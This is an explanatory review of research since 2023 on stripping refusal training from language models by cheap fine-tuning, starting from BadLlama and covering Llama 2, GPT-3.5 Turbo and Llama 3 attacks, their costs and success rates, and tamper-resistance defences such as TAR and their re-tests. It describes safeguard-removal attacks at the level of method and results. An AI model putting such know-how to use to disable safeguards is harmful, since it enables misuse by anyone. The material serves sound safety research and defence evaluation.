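# How BadLlama's finding on removing safety fine-tuning has held up since 2023

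## What BadLlama claimed and how it was tested

BadLlama is a modified version of Llama 2-Chat 13B, a chat model that Meta released in July 2023 after training it to refuse harmful requests. Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) reported in *BadLlama* that they had trained those refusals away with less than $200 of rented computing, and that the model kept most of its general ability. They concluded that refusal training does not prevent misuse once a developer has made a model downloadable.

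Pranav Gade, then affiliated with the AI company Conjecture, did the BadLlama work in the summer of 2023 in a mentorship programme for junior AI safety researchers. His three co-authors, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish, belonged to Palisade Research, which studies the offensive capabilities of AI systems. Gade, Ladish and Lermen published a blog post, *unRLHF*, on 12 October 2023. Gade and his co-authors posted the paper on 31 October and revised it twice in 2024.

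### Weights, refusals and filters

A language model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what text it produces from a given input. Llama 2-Chat 13B has 13 billion of them. A developer sets their values mainly in pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta's pretraining corpus contained 2 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained to follow or decline instructions. Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training that turns the base model into a chat assistant.

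Safety fine-tuning is the part of this later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Meta did it in three steps. First, annotators wrote prompts they thought would draw out unsafe answers, along with a safe answer to each, and Meta trained the model to imitate the safe answers. After a few thousand demonstrations, Meta switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which annotators compared answers to the same prompt and picked the safest. Meta used their choices to train a separate reward model that gives each answer a score r. In its basic form, that training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the loss is small when the chosen answer scores much higher than the rejected one. Meta then adjusted the chat model towards answers with high scores. In the last step, context distillation, Meta put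 a reminder such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of hostile prompts, collected the more careful answers, and trained the model to give them without the reminder.

More than 350 people, including employees, contractors and outside vendors, also probed successive versions of the model for weaknesses. Gade and colleagues say these people worked on the first training step, but Touvron and colleagues describe them as testers. Over several rounds with the 7-billion-parameter model, each tester went from finding an average of 1.8 prompts per hour that drew a violating answer to finding 0.45. This was a serious effort by the standards of 2023, which is partly why the Palisade group chose Llama 2 as its target.

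In addition to training a model to refuse harmful requests, a company that keeps the weights on its own servers can screen what users type and what the model returns, using anything from a keyword list to a second language model, and block the exchange. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Whoever runs a copy decides whether to use a filter, so a user with bad intentions can leave out the sample screening code that Meta published. The refusals are trained into the weights, so every downloaded copy includes them. In a fine-tuning attack, someone trains the released model further to remove its refusals.

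### What the tests measured

Gade and colleagues compared BadLlama, the original Llama 2-Chat 13B, and WizardLM-uncensored. Other developers had built WizardLM-uncensored from Llama 2 13B without guardrails and published it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, where it was then the highest-ranked "uncensored" model derived from Llama 2 13B.

BadLlama mainly measured the refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. The first test used AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions, and allowed each model up to three tries per instruction.

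| Refusal rate on AdvBench | One try | Two tries | Three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 99.03% | 98.84% | 98.65% |
| WizardLM-uncensored | 13.26% | 5.00% | 2.11% |
| BadLlama | 2.11% | 0.38% | 0% |

On a single try, BadLlama declined 11 of the 520 instructions, while the original declined 515. But the scoring was crude. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I cannot", so a refusal in unusual words would pass as compliance, and so would gibberish. The instructions are also repetitive. 24 of them are slight variations on one question about building a bomb, and the set hardly touches large-scale harms such as biological weapons. Gade and colleagues pointed out these faults and gave them as the reason for building their own test.

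That test, RefusalBench, has 783 prompts in seven categories: building weapons, cybercrime, harassment, hate speech, planning homicide, other illicit activities, and misinformation. The team wrote seed prompts by hand and had GPT-4 produce about ten similar ones from each. Three hired raters then judged whether each answer was a refusal, without knowing which model had written it. They disagreed in 3% of cases, which the researchers settled. BadLlama followed about 99.5% of the requests in most categories and 90% in hate speech. WizardLM-uncensored followed between 60% and 80%, and Llama 2-Chat almost none. Later studies often call this measure the attack success rate. It is the share of harmful test requests for which the answer is judged to be an attempt at what was asked, regardless of quality.

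Answer quality matters because a model can avoid refusing outright by answering a slightly different, milder request, which Gade and colleagues call a deflection. To catch these, they had one person grade every answer as unhelpful (0), moderately helpful (0.5) or very helpful (1). BadLlama's average score fell between moderately and very helpful in every category, and was always higher than WizardLM-uncensored's. When a rater ranked the models' answers side by side, BadLlama again did better except on hate speech. The earlier blog post, using about 750 prompts, reported helpful answers to roughly 90% of them for BadLlama and 64% for WizardLM-uncensored. The near-total compliance in the paper therefore does not mean that nearly all the answers were useful, and the usefulness figures depend on the judgement of very few people.

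The team tested general ability on eight common benchmarks. BadLlama scored slightly below Llama 2-Chat on most of them and slightly above it on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. According to the blog post, the losses were a few percentage points at most. The benchmarks don't measure dangerous ability directly, though it is reasonable to infer from them that BadLlama also kept Llama 2-Chat's information about harmful subjects.

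Outsiders could not repeat the experiment either. Gade and colleagues withheld BadLlama's weights, training data and method because they feared misuse, and Gade commented under the blog post that it was meant to convey little beyond the fact that removal was possible and what it cost. That choice is defensible for work of this kind, but it means nobody outside the team can check, for instance, whether the training examples resembled the 783 test prompts, which would inflate the result. A reader of the team's companion post asked for at least the RefusalBench prompts, so that others could test new models on them.

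The paper also covers only one size of one model. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) extended the finding to the 7B and 70B versions within the same budget. Two other groups (Qi et al. and Yang et al.) had published similar results earlier that October.

### What the $200 compares with

Gade and colleagues set the price of removal against the price of pretraining. Meta reported 368,640 GPU hours for the 13B model, a GPU hour being one hour's use of one specialised processor. At $1.50 an hour that comes to $552,960. The whole Llama 2 family took 3,311,616 hours, or $4,967,424. Less than $200 at the same rate buys at most 133 hours, so pretraining the 13B model cost over 2,700 times as much as removing its refusals. (The blog post gives the actual outlay as about $160.)

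The arithmetic is sound, and it shows how much money Meta's release saved an attacker. Someone who wanted an unrestricted model of this quality in 2023 would otherwise have had to spend about half a million dollars on computing alone, and the release cut that to less than $200. Touvron and colleagues describe the same saving as a benefit of openness, since other companies need not pay for pretraining again. The figures don't compare an attacker's effort with a defender's, because the $553,000 covers pretraining and leaves out what Meta spent on safety fine-tuning. Both figures also leave out salaries, including the cost of Gade's summer of work.

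### The fence argument

In the blog post, Gade and colleagues argue that removal is so cheap because RLHF restricts access to a model's abilities without removing them. People can still reach some of these abilities by phrasing requests in ways that safety training did not cover. They call these abilities "jailbreak overhangs". Fine-tuning goes further and removes the restrictions entirely.

Ladish gave a similar account six months later in a podcast interview with Filan (2024), *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*. He said that a base model has learned from plenty of examples of people doing nasty things, and that safety fine-tuning does not remove what it learned: "It's not unlearning." On his account, a few counterexamples are then enough to point the model back to what it already contains. Filan asked why refusing took so much work to instil if it is such a shallow habit. Ladish answered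 that the habit may be shallow but has to cover a very wide range of requests. He added that this was a guess and that he did not have a good understanding of the mechanism.

The BadLlama results are consistent with the view that safety fine-tuning restrains a model without removing its harmful knowledge, though they do not prove it. A training run of at most 133 GPU hours could hardly have taught a model seven fields of wrongdoing from nothing. Meta's training choices also support this view. Pretraining data filtering removes texts on a dangerous subject before a model is first trained, so that the model never learns from them. Touvron and colleagues say they chose not to scrub toxic text from the corpus, partly because a model trained on such text is better at tasks like detecting hate speech. Toxic text is not the same as technical knowledge about weapons, but the general approach was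 to train the model on a wide range of text and restrain it afterwards.

When a model fails to answer a dangerous question, an ordinary test cannot distinguish a lack of knowledge from a learned refusal. In a reply to a reader, Gade suggested that developers remove the safeguards before testing the model's capabilities. If the model still cannot answer, it lacks the knowledge, perhaps because the developer filtered the data well. If it can, the safeguards consisted only of refusals. The difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them is now called the safety gap. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More* (2025) and *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, both build on the same idea.

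### The objection from the base model

Meta had published the base weights of Llama 2 alongside the chat version, so anyone who wanted a model without refusals could start from one that had never had any. It is therefore not obvious what BadLlama adds, a point cfoster0 raised in a comment on the blog post. cfoster0 argued that Meta wanted to give everyday users a chat model that behaved well out of the box and leave technical users free to change it, which publishing the base weights made easier. On this reading, Meta never meant its refusals to withstand people who alter the weights, so it is wrong to call the result a failure.

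Gade made two replies. The first was that Meta clearly cared about safety, since it had held back the 34B model for not meeting its standards. This argument is weak, because Touvron and colleagues say only that they lacked the time to test the 34B model sufficiently, and because, as cfoster0 answered, a company that wanted good behaviour out of the box would have done the same. The second reply is stronger. Gade conceded that training a base model to do anything one likes is unsurprising, but argued that a chat model with its refusals removed is more helpful and more pleasant to talk to, because the attacker inherits all of Meta's work on making the assistant useful.

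The paper offers some evidence for this, since WizardLM-uncensored started from the base model and the raters found it less helpful than BadLlama. But this is a single comparison, and the two models also had different training data and makers. If the objection is right and the base model is nearly as useful to an attacker as BadLlama, then Meta's safety fine-tuning protected even less than the paper says. cfoster0's point about intent still stands, because the paper shows what refusals cannot do but not whether Meta ever relied on them to do it.

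### Three claims to keep apart

The paper runs together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that removal is cheap. The evidence for this is strong for Llama 2-Chat 13B, and the low price surprised even people who expected the attack to work. Interconnects' *Undoing RLHF and the brittleness of safe LLMs* reports having expected it to take a few months of research. But the price was measured on one model in 2023. It could fall as attackers' methods improve, as *Badllama 3* (2024) reported for a later Llama, or rise if developers learn to build in tamper resistance, meaning safeguards that survive deliberate changes to the weights.

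BadLlama also claims that a model loses little ability when its safety fine-tuning is removed. Results on eight general benchmarks support this, though none of them tested dangerous skills. A defence could disprove this claim but not the first if refusals were still cheap to remove but the model no longer worked properly without them.

The last claim, on policy, is that developers must take fine-tuning attacks into account when they decide whether to release weights. The paper puts this moderately, asking for more comprehensive risk assessments. The companion post by the same group, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training*, goes further: "if you can't limit the behavior, you need to limit the distribution." One reader of the post objected that recipes for drugs and explosives are easier to find with a search engine than to extract from a model. In the 2024 interview, Ladish largely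 accepted the point about Llama 2, saying that BadLlama would answer any question but was "just not that smart", and that the right measure of harm is what a model adds to a web search. The paper does not measure this. Its argument for caution rests on a forecast that future models will be able to do much more damage, so this claim depends more than the others on how capable open-weight models have since become.

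## The same result on other models, 2023 to 2026

BadLlama was not the first or the cheapest demonstration of its kind. Two other papers came out on 4 and 5 October 2023, a week before the Palisade group's blog post, and the BadLlama paper cites both. Gade had done the training over the summer, so three groups found much the same thing independently at about the same time. Later studies repeated the result on larger and newer models.

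### Eight models from five organisations

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked eight chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters: two sizes each of Llama 2-Chat (Meta), Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) and Vicuna (Large Model Systems Organization), and one each of Falcon (Technology Innovation Institute) and InternLM (Shanghai AI Laboratory). Each attack used 100 examples and took about one GPU hour.

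The researchers then asked each model 200 harmful questions on three subjects that the training examples had left out, so a model could not do well by repeating what it had just learned. A program filtered the answers first and people checked the rest, because the models sometimes opened with a refusal and then answered anyway. The eight models gave violating answers to between 0% and 25.5% of the questions before the attack, and to between 98.0% and 99.5% afterwards. Llama 2-Chat 13B went from 0% to 99.5%, and two annotators put 76% of its answers in the worst of five grades of harm.

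The attack barely changed the models' general ability. Average scores across six benchmarks went from 55.8 to 55.1 for Llama 2-Chat 13B, from 47.2 to 47.3 for the 7B version, and from 46.2 to 48.8 for InternLM. The attack also worked in languages that the examples did not cover. When the researchers translated the questions, the altered Llama 2-Chat 13B gave violating answers to 98.5% of them in Chinese and 92.5% in French. The original model was already less reliable at refusing outside English, giving violating answers to 19.5% of the questions in Chinese and 19.0% in French, but none in English.

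Yang and colleagues extend BadLlama's finding to models from several developers. A result on one model left open the possibility that Meta's procedure was unusually weak. Where Yang and colleagues knew how much safety data a developer had used, the amount ranged from 70,000 to 200,000 examples. Fine-tuning on 100 examples from an attacker undid the safety training in all of those models.

Yang's group needed only one GPU hour for the same 13B model, or $1.50 at the rate that Gade and colleagues used. That leaves out the work of assembling the examples, but when BadLlama was published, its $200 price was still far above the lowest possible.

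### A closed model, and damage by accident

Both of these papers concern models that anyone can download. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) extended the finding to GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights OpenAI kept on its own servers. OpenAI sold a fine-tuning service that trained a private copy of the model on examples a customer uploaded. The customer could then use that copy without having access to the weights.

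The test used 330 harmful prompts, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Llama 2-Chat 7B's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.0% with 100.

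OpenAI screened the training data that customers uploaded, but all of these examples passed. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples with no overtly harmful content. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged these, and fine-tuning on them still raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 0% to 87.3%. They told OpenAI before publishing, and noted that the company might since have added protections.

A company that hosts its model has remedies that Meta gave up when it released Llama 2. It can reject an upload, decline to deploy the finished model, or add its own safety examples to every customer's data. When the researchers mixed 100 safety examples with 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. That is still far above the original 1.8%, but nobody can impose even this partial protection on someone who has downloaded the weights. The result partly supports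 BadLlama's policy claim, since keeping the weights private leaves the developer with ways to intervene. It also limits the claim, since customers can still weaken a private model's safety training if the developer sells fine-tuning.

Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it to. They trained models on public collections of ordinary instructions, as a business adapting a chatbot might. One collection raised the harmfulness rate of Llama 2-Chat 7B from 0.3% to 16.1%, and that of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8%. A second collection raised both rates somewhat less. The paper suggests that the models may be forgetting their earlier training, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with refusing, but it doesn't decide between the two.

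The accidental damage is much smaller than what a deliberate attack does. But unlike the attacker in BadLlama, a company that fine-tunes a model for customer service presumably wants to keep the refusals, and it would have no reason to notice the loss unless it repeated the safety tests afterwards. The accidental damage also fits Ladish's guess that refusing is a shallow habit.

### From $200 to 50 cents

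In Palisade's other result of October 2023, Lermen and colleagues removed safety fine-tuning from a larger model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, the most capable open-weight model at its release. They used one GPU and a budget of less than $200, which also covered producing the training examples. On RefusalBench, the original model refused 744 of 783 prompts and the altered model refused 5. On AdvBench, the altered model refused 5 of 520. The team checked the RefusalBench answers by program and by hand and kept the higher count of refusals, a stricter procedure than the phrase-matching BadLlama used on AdvBench. Scores on two general benchmarks rose by one percentage point each.

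They also tested a simple trick with the wording of the prompt, which requires no training. With it, the Llama 2-Chat models refused between 35% and 55% of AdvBench requests, while the altered 7B and 70B models refused none.

The team could fine-tune a model with five times as many parameters on the same budget because it used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a much smaller set of added numbers. In July 2024 Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research used faster versions of this approach on Meta's next generation of models. *Badllama 3* reports that an industry-standard method removed the refusals of Llama 3 8B in five minutes for less than $0.50, and those of Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Newer methods cut these times to one minute and 30 minutes. Removing the smaller model's refusals was also possible on a free cloud service,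 where it took half an hour. The result is a file under 100 megabytes that other people can attach to their own copies of Llama 3, so only one person has to do the fine-tuning.

Volkov measured the attack success rate on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, using a classifier to judge the answers. For requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, the standard method raised Llama 3 8B's rate from 3.57% to 96.43%. Rates in the other categories rose to similar levels, except for copyright, where an answer counts only if the model reproduces the protected text correctly.

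The paper's tables only partly support its conclusion that safety fine-tuning can be removed "without compromising performance". On a shortened set of school maths problems, Llama 3 8B scored 75.95% before the attack and 67.64% after the standard method, a loss of about a ninth. Two newer methods lowered its score by 5.5 and 4.5 points. The 70B model dropped from 91.57% to 86.99% with the standard method and to 83.84% with one of the newer ones, but gained slightly with the other. Most other scores moved by less than three points. The short tests are noisy, and one common-sense score rose by more than four points for no obvious reason. But maths scores fell in five of the six comparisons, and they also fell for most of the models that Yang and colleagues attacked, by three points at most. Removing safety fine-tuning seems to leave general knowledge almost intact but may slightly weaken reasoning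 over several steps.

*Badllama 3* reports that the time needed to remove safety fine-tuning fell from hundreds of GPU hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in its own tests in 2024. The time did fall, but the two earlier figures are shaky. The 2022 figure is an extrapolation from a project that taught a small base model to follow instructions, which is a different task from removing refusals. The 2023 figure is BadLlama's own, and Yang's group needed only one hour that same October.

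Palisade has also given two conflicting accounts of how BadLlama was trained. Gade and colleagues write that they stayed under $200 even without parameter-efficient techniques. *Badllama 3* lists BadLlama as an earlier use of such a technique, and cites private communication for the training hours. Because Palisade never published its method, outsiders can't tell which account is correct. If the later one is, the $200 already included the main saving, and the drop to 50 cents is due more to faster software, smaller models and better training examples.

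Volkov expected a further two- to tenfold cut in 2025. There seems to be no like-for-like measurement to test this. The nearest evidence is WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story from May, which reports that automated software can now strip a model's guardrails in as little as a few minutes. That is roughly the time Volkov reported in 2024, but Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the job used to need a senior data scientist and now needs a laptop costing about $400. With computing costs at 50 cents, another tenfold cut would hardly affect anyone's decision, but a fall in the skill required could matter a good deal.

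### Twenty-one models in 2026

The studies from 2023 and 2024 each chose their own test, and none set a fixed standard for how useful the model had to remain after an attack. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied the same procedure to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion parameters. For each pairing of a model with one of nine kinds of tampering, an automated search tried 40 configurations. The researchers then kept the most harmful result among those that lost no more than 10% of the model's original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. BadLlama's second claim, that the model loses little ability, was therefore a condition for counting an attack.

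They scored harm with StrongREJECT, which rates each answer from 0 to 1 based on whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. Under the worst attack, all 21 models scored above 0.74, including five versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to resist such attacks. Ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had worst-case scores from 0.86 to 0.90. Harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores, as Qi's group had found in 2023.

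The 10% limit was necessary. Without it, the search found a version of Qwen3-8B that looked highly harmful but whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%. An attacker who modifies a model too aggressively can ruin its capabilities, and counting only refusals would make the attack look successful.

These results also bear on the objection that an attacker could start from the base model. Yang's group, like Gade, had answered that chat models are worth attacking because they already follow instructions. Hossain and colleagues attacked both kinds. Among Llama 3 models, the chat versions ended up more harmful than the base versions, apparently because they gave better answers, but the difference was very modest at 3 and 8 billion parameters. Among Qwen3 models, the base versions ended up more harmful. The 4-billion-parameter base model averaged 0.84 across malicious attacks, compared with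 0.76 for its chat version. Only the Llama 3 results therefore give Gade's answer some support. An attacker who trains a base model directly seems to lose little, which makes the chat models' original refusals look even less important.

Preliminary runs on two larger models gave no sign that size protects against attack. With one type of attack, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, both higher than the 8-billion-parameter models from the same families. The study stops at 70 billion parameters, so applying it to the largest open-weight models of 2026 requires some extrapolation, though nothing in the results from 7 to 70 billion suggests that the pattern would change in larger models.

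### Unrestricted models in circulation

Gade and colleagues predicted that developers would "train and publicly release unrestricted variants of more capable models". In 2023 they pointed to such variants of Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon, which they thought were the work of a small number of committed developers. *Badllama 3* notes that a good unrestricted version of Llama 3 70B was publicly available 20 days after Meta released the original.

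By July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their guardrails removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). WYSU reported that, as of May 2026, over 6,000 models on the site had lost their refusals through a single method, abliteration, compared with about 600 in 2024. Abliteration edits the weights directly instead of training on further examples, so it is not strictly a fine-tuning attack. Volkov tested a version of it alongside other methods in 2024 and got much the same results.

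The prediction has clearly come true, but the upload counts are imprecise. Uploaders choose the tags themselves, and nobody has tested thousands of these models to see how often they still refuse. The same altered model can also appear several times in different file formats. Upload counts are also a poor measure of use, because the models run on people's own computers, where neither the developer nor Hugging Face can see what anyone asks. WYSU's evidence of misuse is anecdotal. In one example, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. Schwartz also mentions legitimate uses, including cybersecurity research.

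### Costs and results side by side

| Study | Model | Size | Reported cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2-Chat | 13B | 1 GPU hour | Violating answers: 0% to 99.5% |
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Not public | Under $0.20 | Answers with the top harm score: 1.8% to 88.8% |
| Gade and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2-Chat | 13B | Under $200 | Refusals on AdvBench: 99.03% to 2.11% |
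| Lermen and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2-Chat | 70B | Under $200 | Refusals on RefusalBench: 95% to 0.6% |
| *Badllama 3*, 2024 | Llama 3 | 8B | Under $0.50 | Attack success in six HarmBench categories: 0–23% to 86–97% |
| *Badllama 3*, 2024 | Llama 3 | 70B | Under $2.50 | Attack success in the same categories: 6–40% to 91–100% |
| Hossain and colleagues, 2026 | 21 models | Up to 8B | Not given | Worst-case harm score above 0.74 out of 1 for every model |
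| Hossain and colleagues, 2026 | Llama 3 | 70B | Not given | Harm score of 0.93 out of 1 |

The last column is not a reliable way to rank the attacks, because the studies measured harmfulness differently. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2-Chat 7B gave violating answers to 98.5% of questions in Yang's test but had a harmfulness rate of 80.0% in Qi's. The two groups used different examples, questions and scoring rules. Yang's group counted any answer that broke the rules, while Qi's counted only answers to which GPT-4 gave the highest of five marks. BadLlama's AdvBench figure comes from phrase-matching, which is more lenient than either method. A StrongREJECT score is an average of how compliant, specific and convincing the answers were, not a percentage of answers, so a model could score 0.93 without complying every time.

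The costs aren't directly comparable either. The $200 for the 70B model includes producing the training examples, whereas Volkov's 50 cents covers only computing, with examples reused from the two earlier Palisade projects. The $0.20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo is what OpenAI charged its customers. Some of the apparent fall in cost since 2023 therefore comes from differences in what each group counted, although almost anyone could afford even the highest figure in the table.

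## Training open models to resist fine-tuning

Most of the models in the studies above had safety training that was not designed to survive changes to the weights. Since 2024, several groups have tried to build safeguards that can. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) presented one of the first methods, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). In TAR, the defender repeatedly fine-tunes the model as an attacker would, each time adjusting the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage.

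### How TAR works

TAR starts from an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering. For refusals, this was the training Meta had already given Llama 3 8B. To restrict dangerous knowledge, the team used a method called Random Mapping. Each layer of a model represents every token as a long list of numbers. Random Mapping trains the model to match its representations of text on the dangerous subject to random lists of numbers, while preserving its ability to predict ordinary text.

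The next stage has an inner loop and an outer update. In the inner loop, the defender picks a simulated attack and runs 64 steps of harmful fine-tuning, each of which adjusts the weights once. The defender then measures how much of the safeguard is left.

In the outer update, the defender changes the pre-attack weights in the direction that would have left the attacked model safer. Calculating this direction exactly would require tracing each change through all 64 steps of the attack, which takes too much computation for a model of this size. TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, so it calculates the correction at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones. The team repeated this cycle 750 times to restrict dangerous knowledge and 100 times to train refusals.

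The whole procedure looks for weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

In this formula, attack(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over the defender's simulated attacks. D_TR is a set of harmful requests, or of texts on the dangerous subject, that the simulated attacks did not train on. L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is low when the safeguard has survived the attack. D_retain is a set of ordinary texts, and L_retain is low when the model still handles them well. The two λs set the balance between resistance and ability.

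The term that preserves ability has two parts:

L_retain = E[L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖²]

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the next token of an ordinary text x. The other part penalises the model if its internal representations h of x differ from those of θ₀, the model just after the initial safeguard was applied.

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. An older approach tried to keep the attacker's training loss high, but Tamirisa's team found that this only made the first few steps of an attack fail, and the attacker then recovered quickly. For dangerous knowledge, TAR therefore rewards entropy, so that the attacked model is as uncertain as possible about each next token. For refusals, L_TR is low when the attacked model is still more likely to refuse than to give a harmful answer.

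### Restricting hazardous knowledge

The first experiment tests a model's knowledge, whereas BadLlama was about its willingness to answer. The team measured this knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber threats. The questions don't ask for dangerous instructions directly, and guessing scores 25%. The team ran 26 fine-tuning attacks on the biosecurity version of the model and 24 on each of the others, mostly for 500 steps.

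| WMDP score, Llama 3 8B | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| TAR, before attack | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| TAR, average after attack | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Best of four other methods, average after attack | 61.3% | 44.3% | 41.3% |

The other methods mostly hid the knowledge until someone fine-tuned the model, whereas TAR kept the average score close to random guessing. TAR also lowered scores on a broad test of unrelated knowledge by between 7.5 and 12.6 percentage points, a much larger loss than removing refusals usually causes. People could still adapt the model for harmless purposes. Fine-tuning the biosecurity version on economics raised its economics score by 5 points and its WMDP score by only 2.

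TAR worked best against attacks the defenders had thought of. In earlier versions, one kind of attack brought the biosecurity score back up to 58.7%. When the team added a short version of that attack to the inner loop, the score fell to 29.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues take this as a sign that defenders can patch such gaps, though they can do so only before the model is released.

### Preserving refusals

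TAR did much worse at preserving refusals, the safeguard that BadLlama removed. The team ran five fine-tuning attacks and measured the attack success rate on HarmBench, using prompts that try to trick the model into complying. After the attacks, the TAR model's average rate was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama 3 8B. Before any attack, its rate was 31.4%, more than double the ordinary model's 14.7%. TAR also lowered the model's score on a test of conversational ability from 8.1 to 6.3.

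A developer who used this version would therefore release a model that was noticeably less safe for everyone who left the weights alone, and would gain less than 9 points of protection against people who changed them. The team says it did not prioritize the rate before attack, and suggests combining TAR with a stronger initial safeguard. One candidate is representation rerouting. Of the five models compared, the one that used it had the lowest rate before the attacks (1.4%) and the highest afterwards (84.8%), so resisting clever prompts evidently does not ensure resistance to fine-tuning.

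### The re-test of December 2024

Xiangyu Qi, who had led the 2023 study of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then worked with a group from Princeton and Google to re-test two defences: the knowledge version of TAR, and RepNoise, an earlier defence for refusals that pushes a model's internal representations of harmful questions towards random noise. Their paper, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024), left out TAR's refusal version because TAR's designers had reported that it brought only a marginal benefit.

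The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Qi's group repeated three of the original attacks on the published model, using the designers' code. They ran each attack five times, with the training examples in a different random order each time. The paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the biosecurity score to about 45%. In the re-test, the best run of each attack raised it above 60%. RepNoise had a similar weakness. In two of the three settings tested, the most harmful of five runs produced a model about as harmful as an attacked model with no defence. The best run matters because an attacker can easily run the same attack five times and keep the best result.

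Both defences did worse when the group replaced the designers' training code with a standard implementation, and small changes to the training schedule made attacks on TAR succeed consistently. The first published TAR model did no better than guessing on WMDP questions in the benchmark's usual format, but scored above 45% on the same questions in the model's normal chat format. A second release fixed this, but the new model reacted too strongly to harmless questions about biology.

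These results also cast doubt on whether either method removes knowledge at all. Fine-tuning on harmless data that should have contained nothing about the restricted subject restored much of the lost ability. Qi, Wei and colleagues suspect that TAR worked mainly by making the first steps of an attacker's training unstable. If so, TAR is much closer than its designers intended to the safety fine-tuning that BadLlama removed, because the knowledge is still in the model for anyone who gets past those first steps.

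Tamirisa's team revised its paper in response. It traced the chat-format weakness to restricted material accidentally included in its set of ordinary texts. It also found a bug that had made its tests use only data orders already used in training. With both problems fixed, TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps still varied with the order of the data, but at 500 steps it was consistent for nearly all the attacks. The team now claims resistance to hundreds of steps, which is useful but far less than it originally claimed.

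Qi's group wants future papers to specify which changes to a model a defence should withstand. It compares this to the rating of burglar-resistant safes, where one grade certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. It also asks for adaptive attacks (ones designed with knowledge of the defence), repeated runs, several measures of harm and wider tests of lost ability. Averaging results across attacks can mislead, because an attacker will use whichever attack works. Both groups found that parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the cheap approach behind *Badllama 3*, got past TAR, but it made up only 2 of the 28 attacks in the original average.

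### Comparisons in 2026

*TamperBench*, by Hossain and colleagues, follows much of this advice and searches for the most damaging version of each attack. In its tests, the published TAR model's worst-case harm score was 0.12 lower than the ordinary Llama 3 8B's 0.88. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary model. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

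They also rebuilt seven defences, including TAR, and applied each to three models. With four of the defences, the average harm score after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended average on both chat models tested. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 0.1, yet average harm scores after the attacks were still at least 0.70. TAR lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

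The defences did better against a weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples. After some tuning, a defence called Booster cut the harm score of an attacked Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but with the base version of Llama 3 8B the score was still 0.41. Such defences may help a company whose fine-tuning data includes a little harmful material by mistake. Under the full-strength attack, the harm score was still 0.82 or higher with every tuned defence.

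A 2025 review by Stephen Casper and others, which Hossain's group cites, describes the same gap across the field. Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, but outside testers have found that the best defences withstand several hundred steps.

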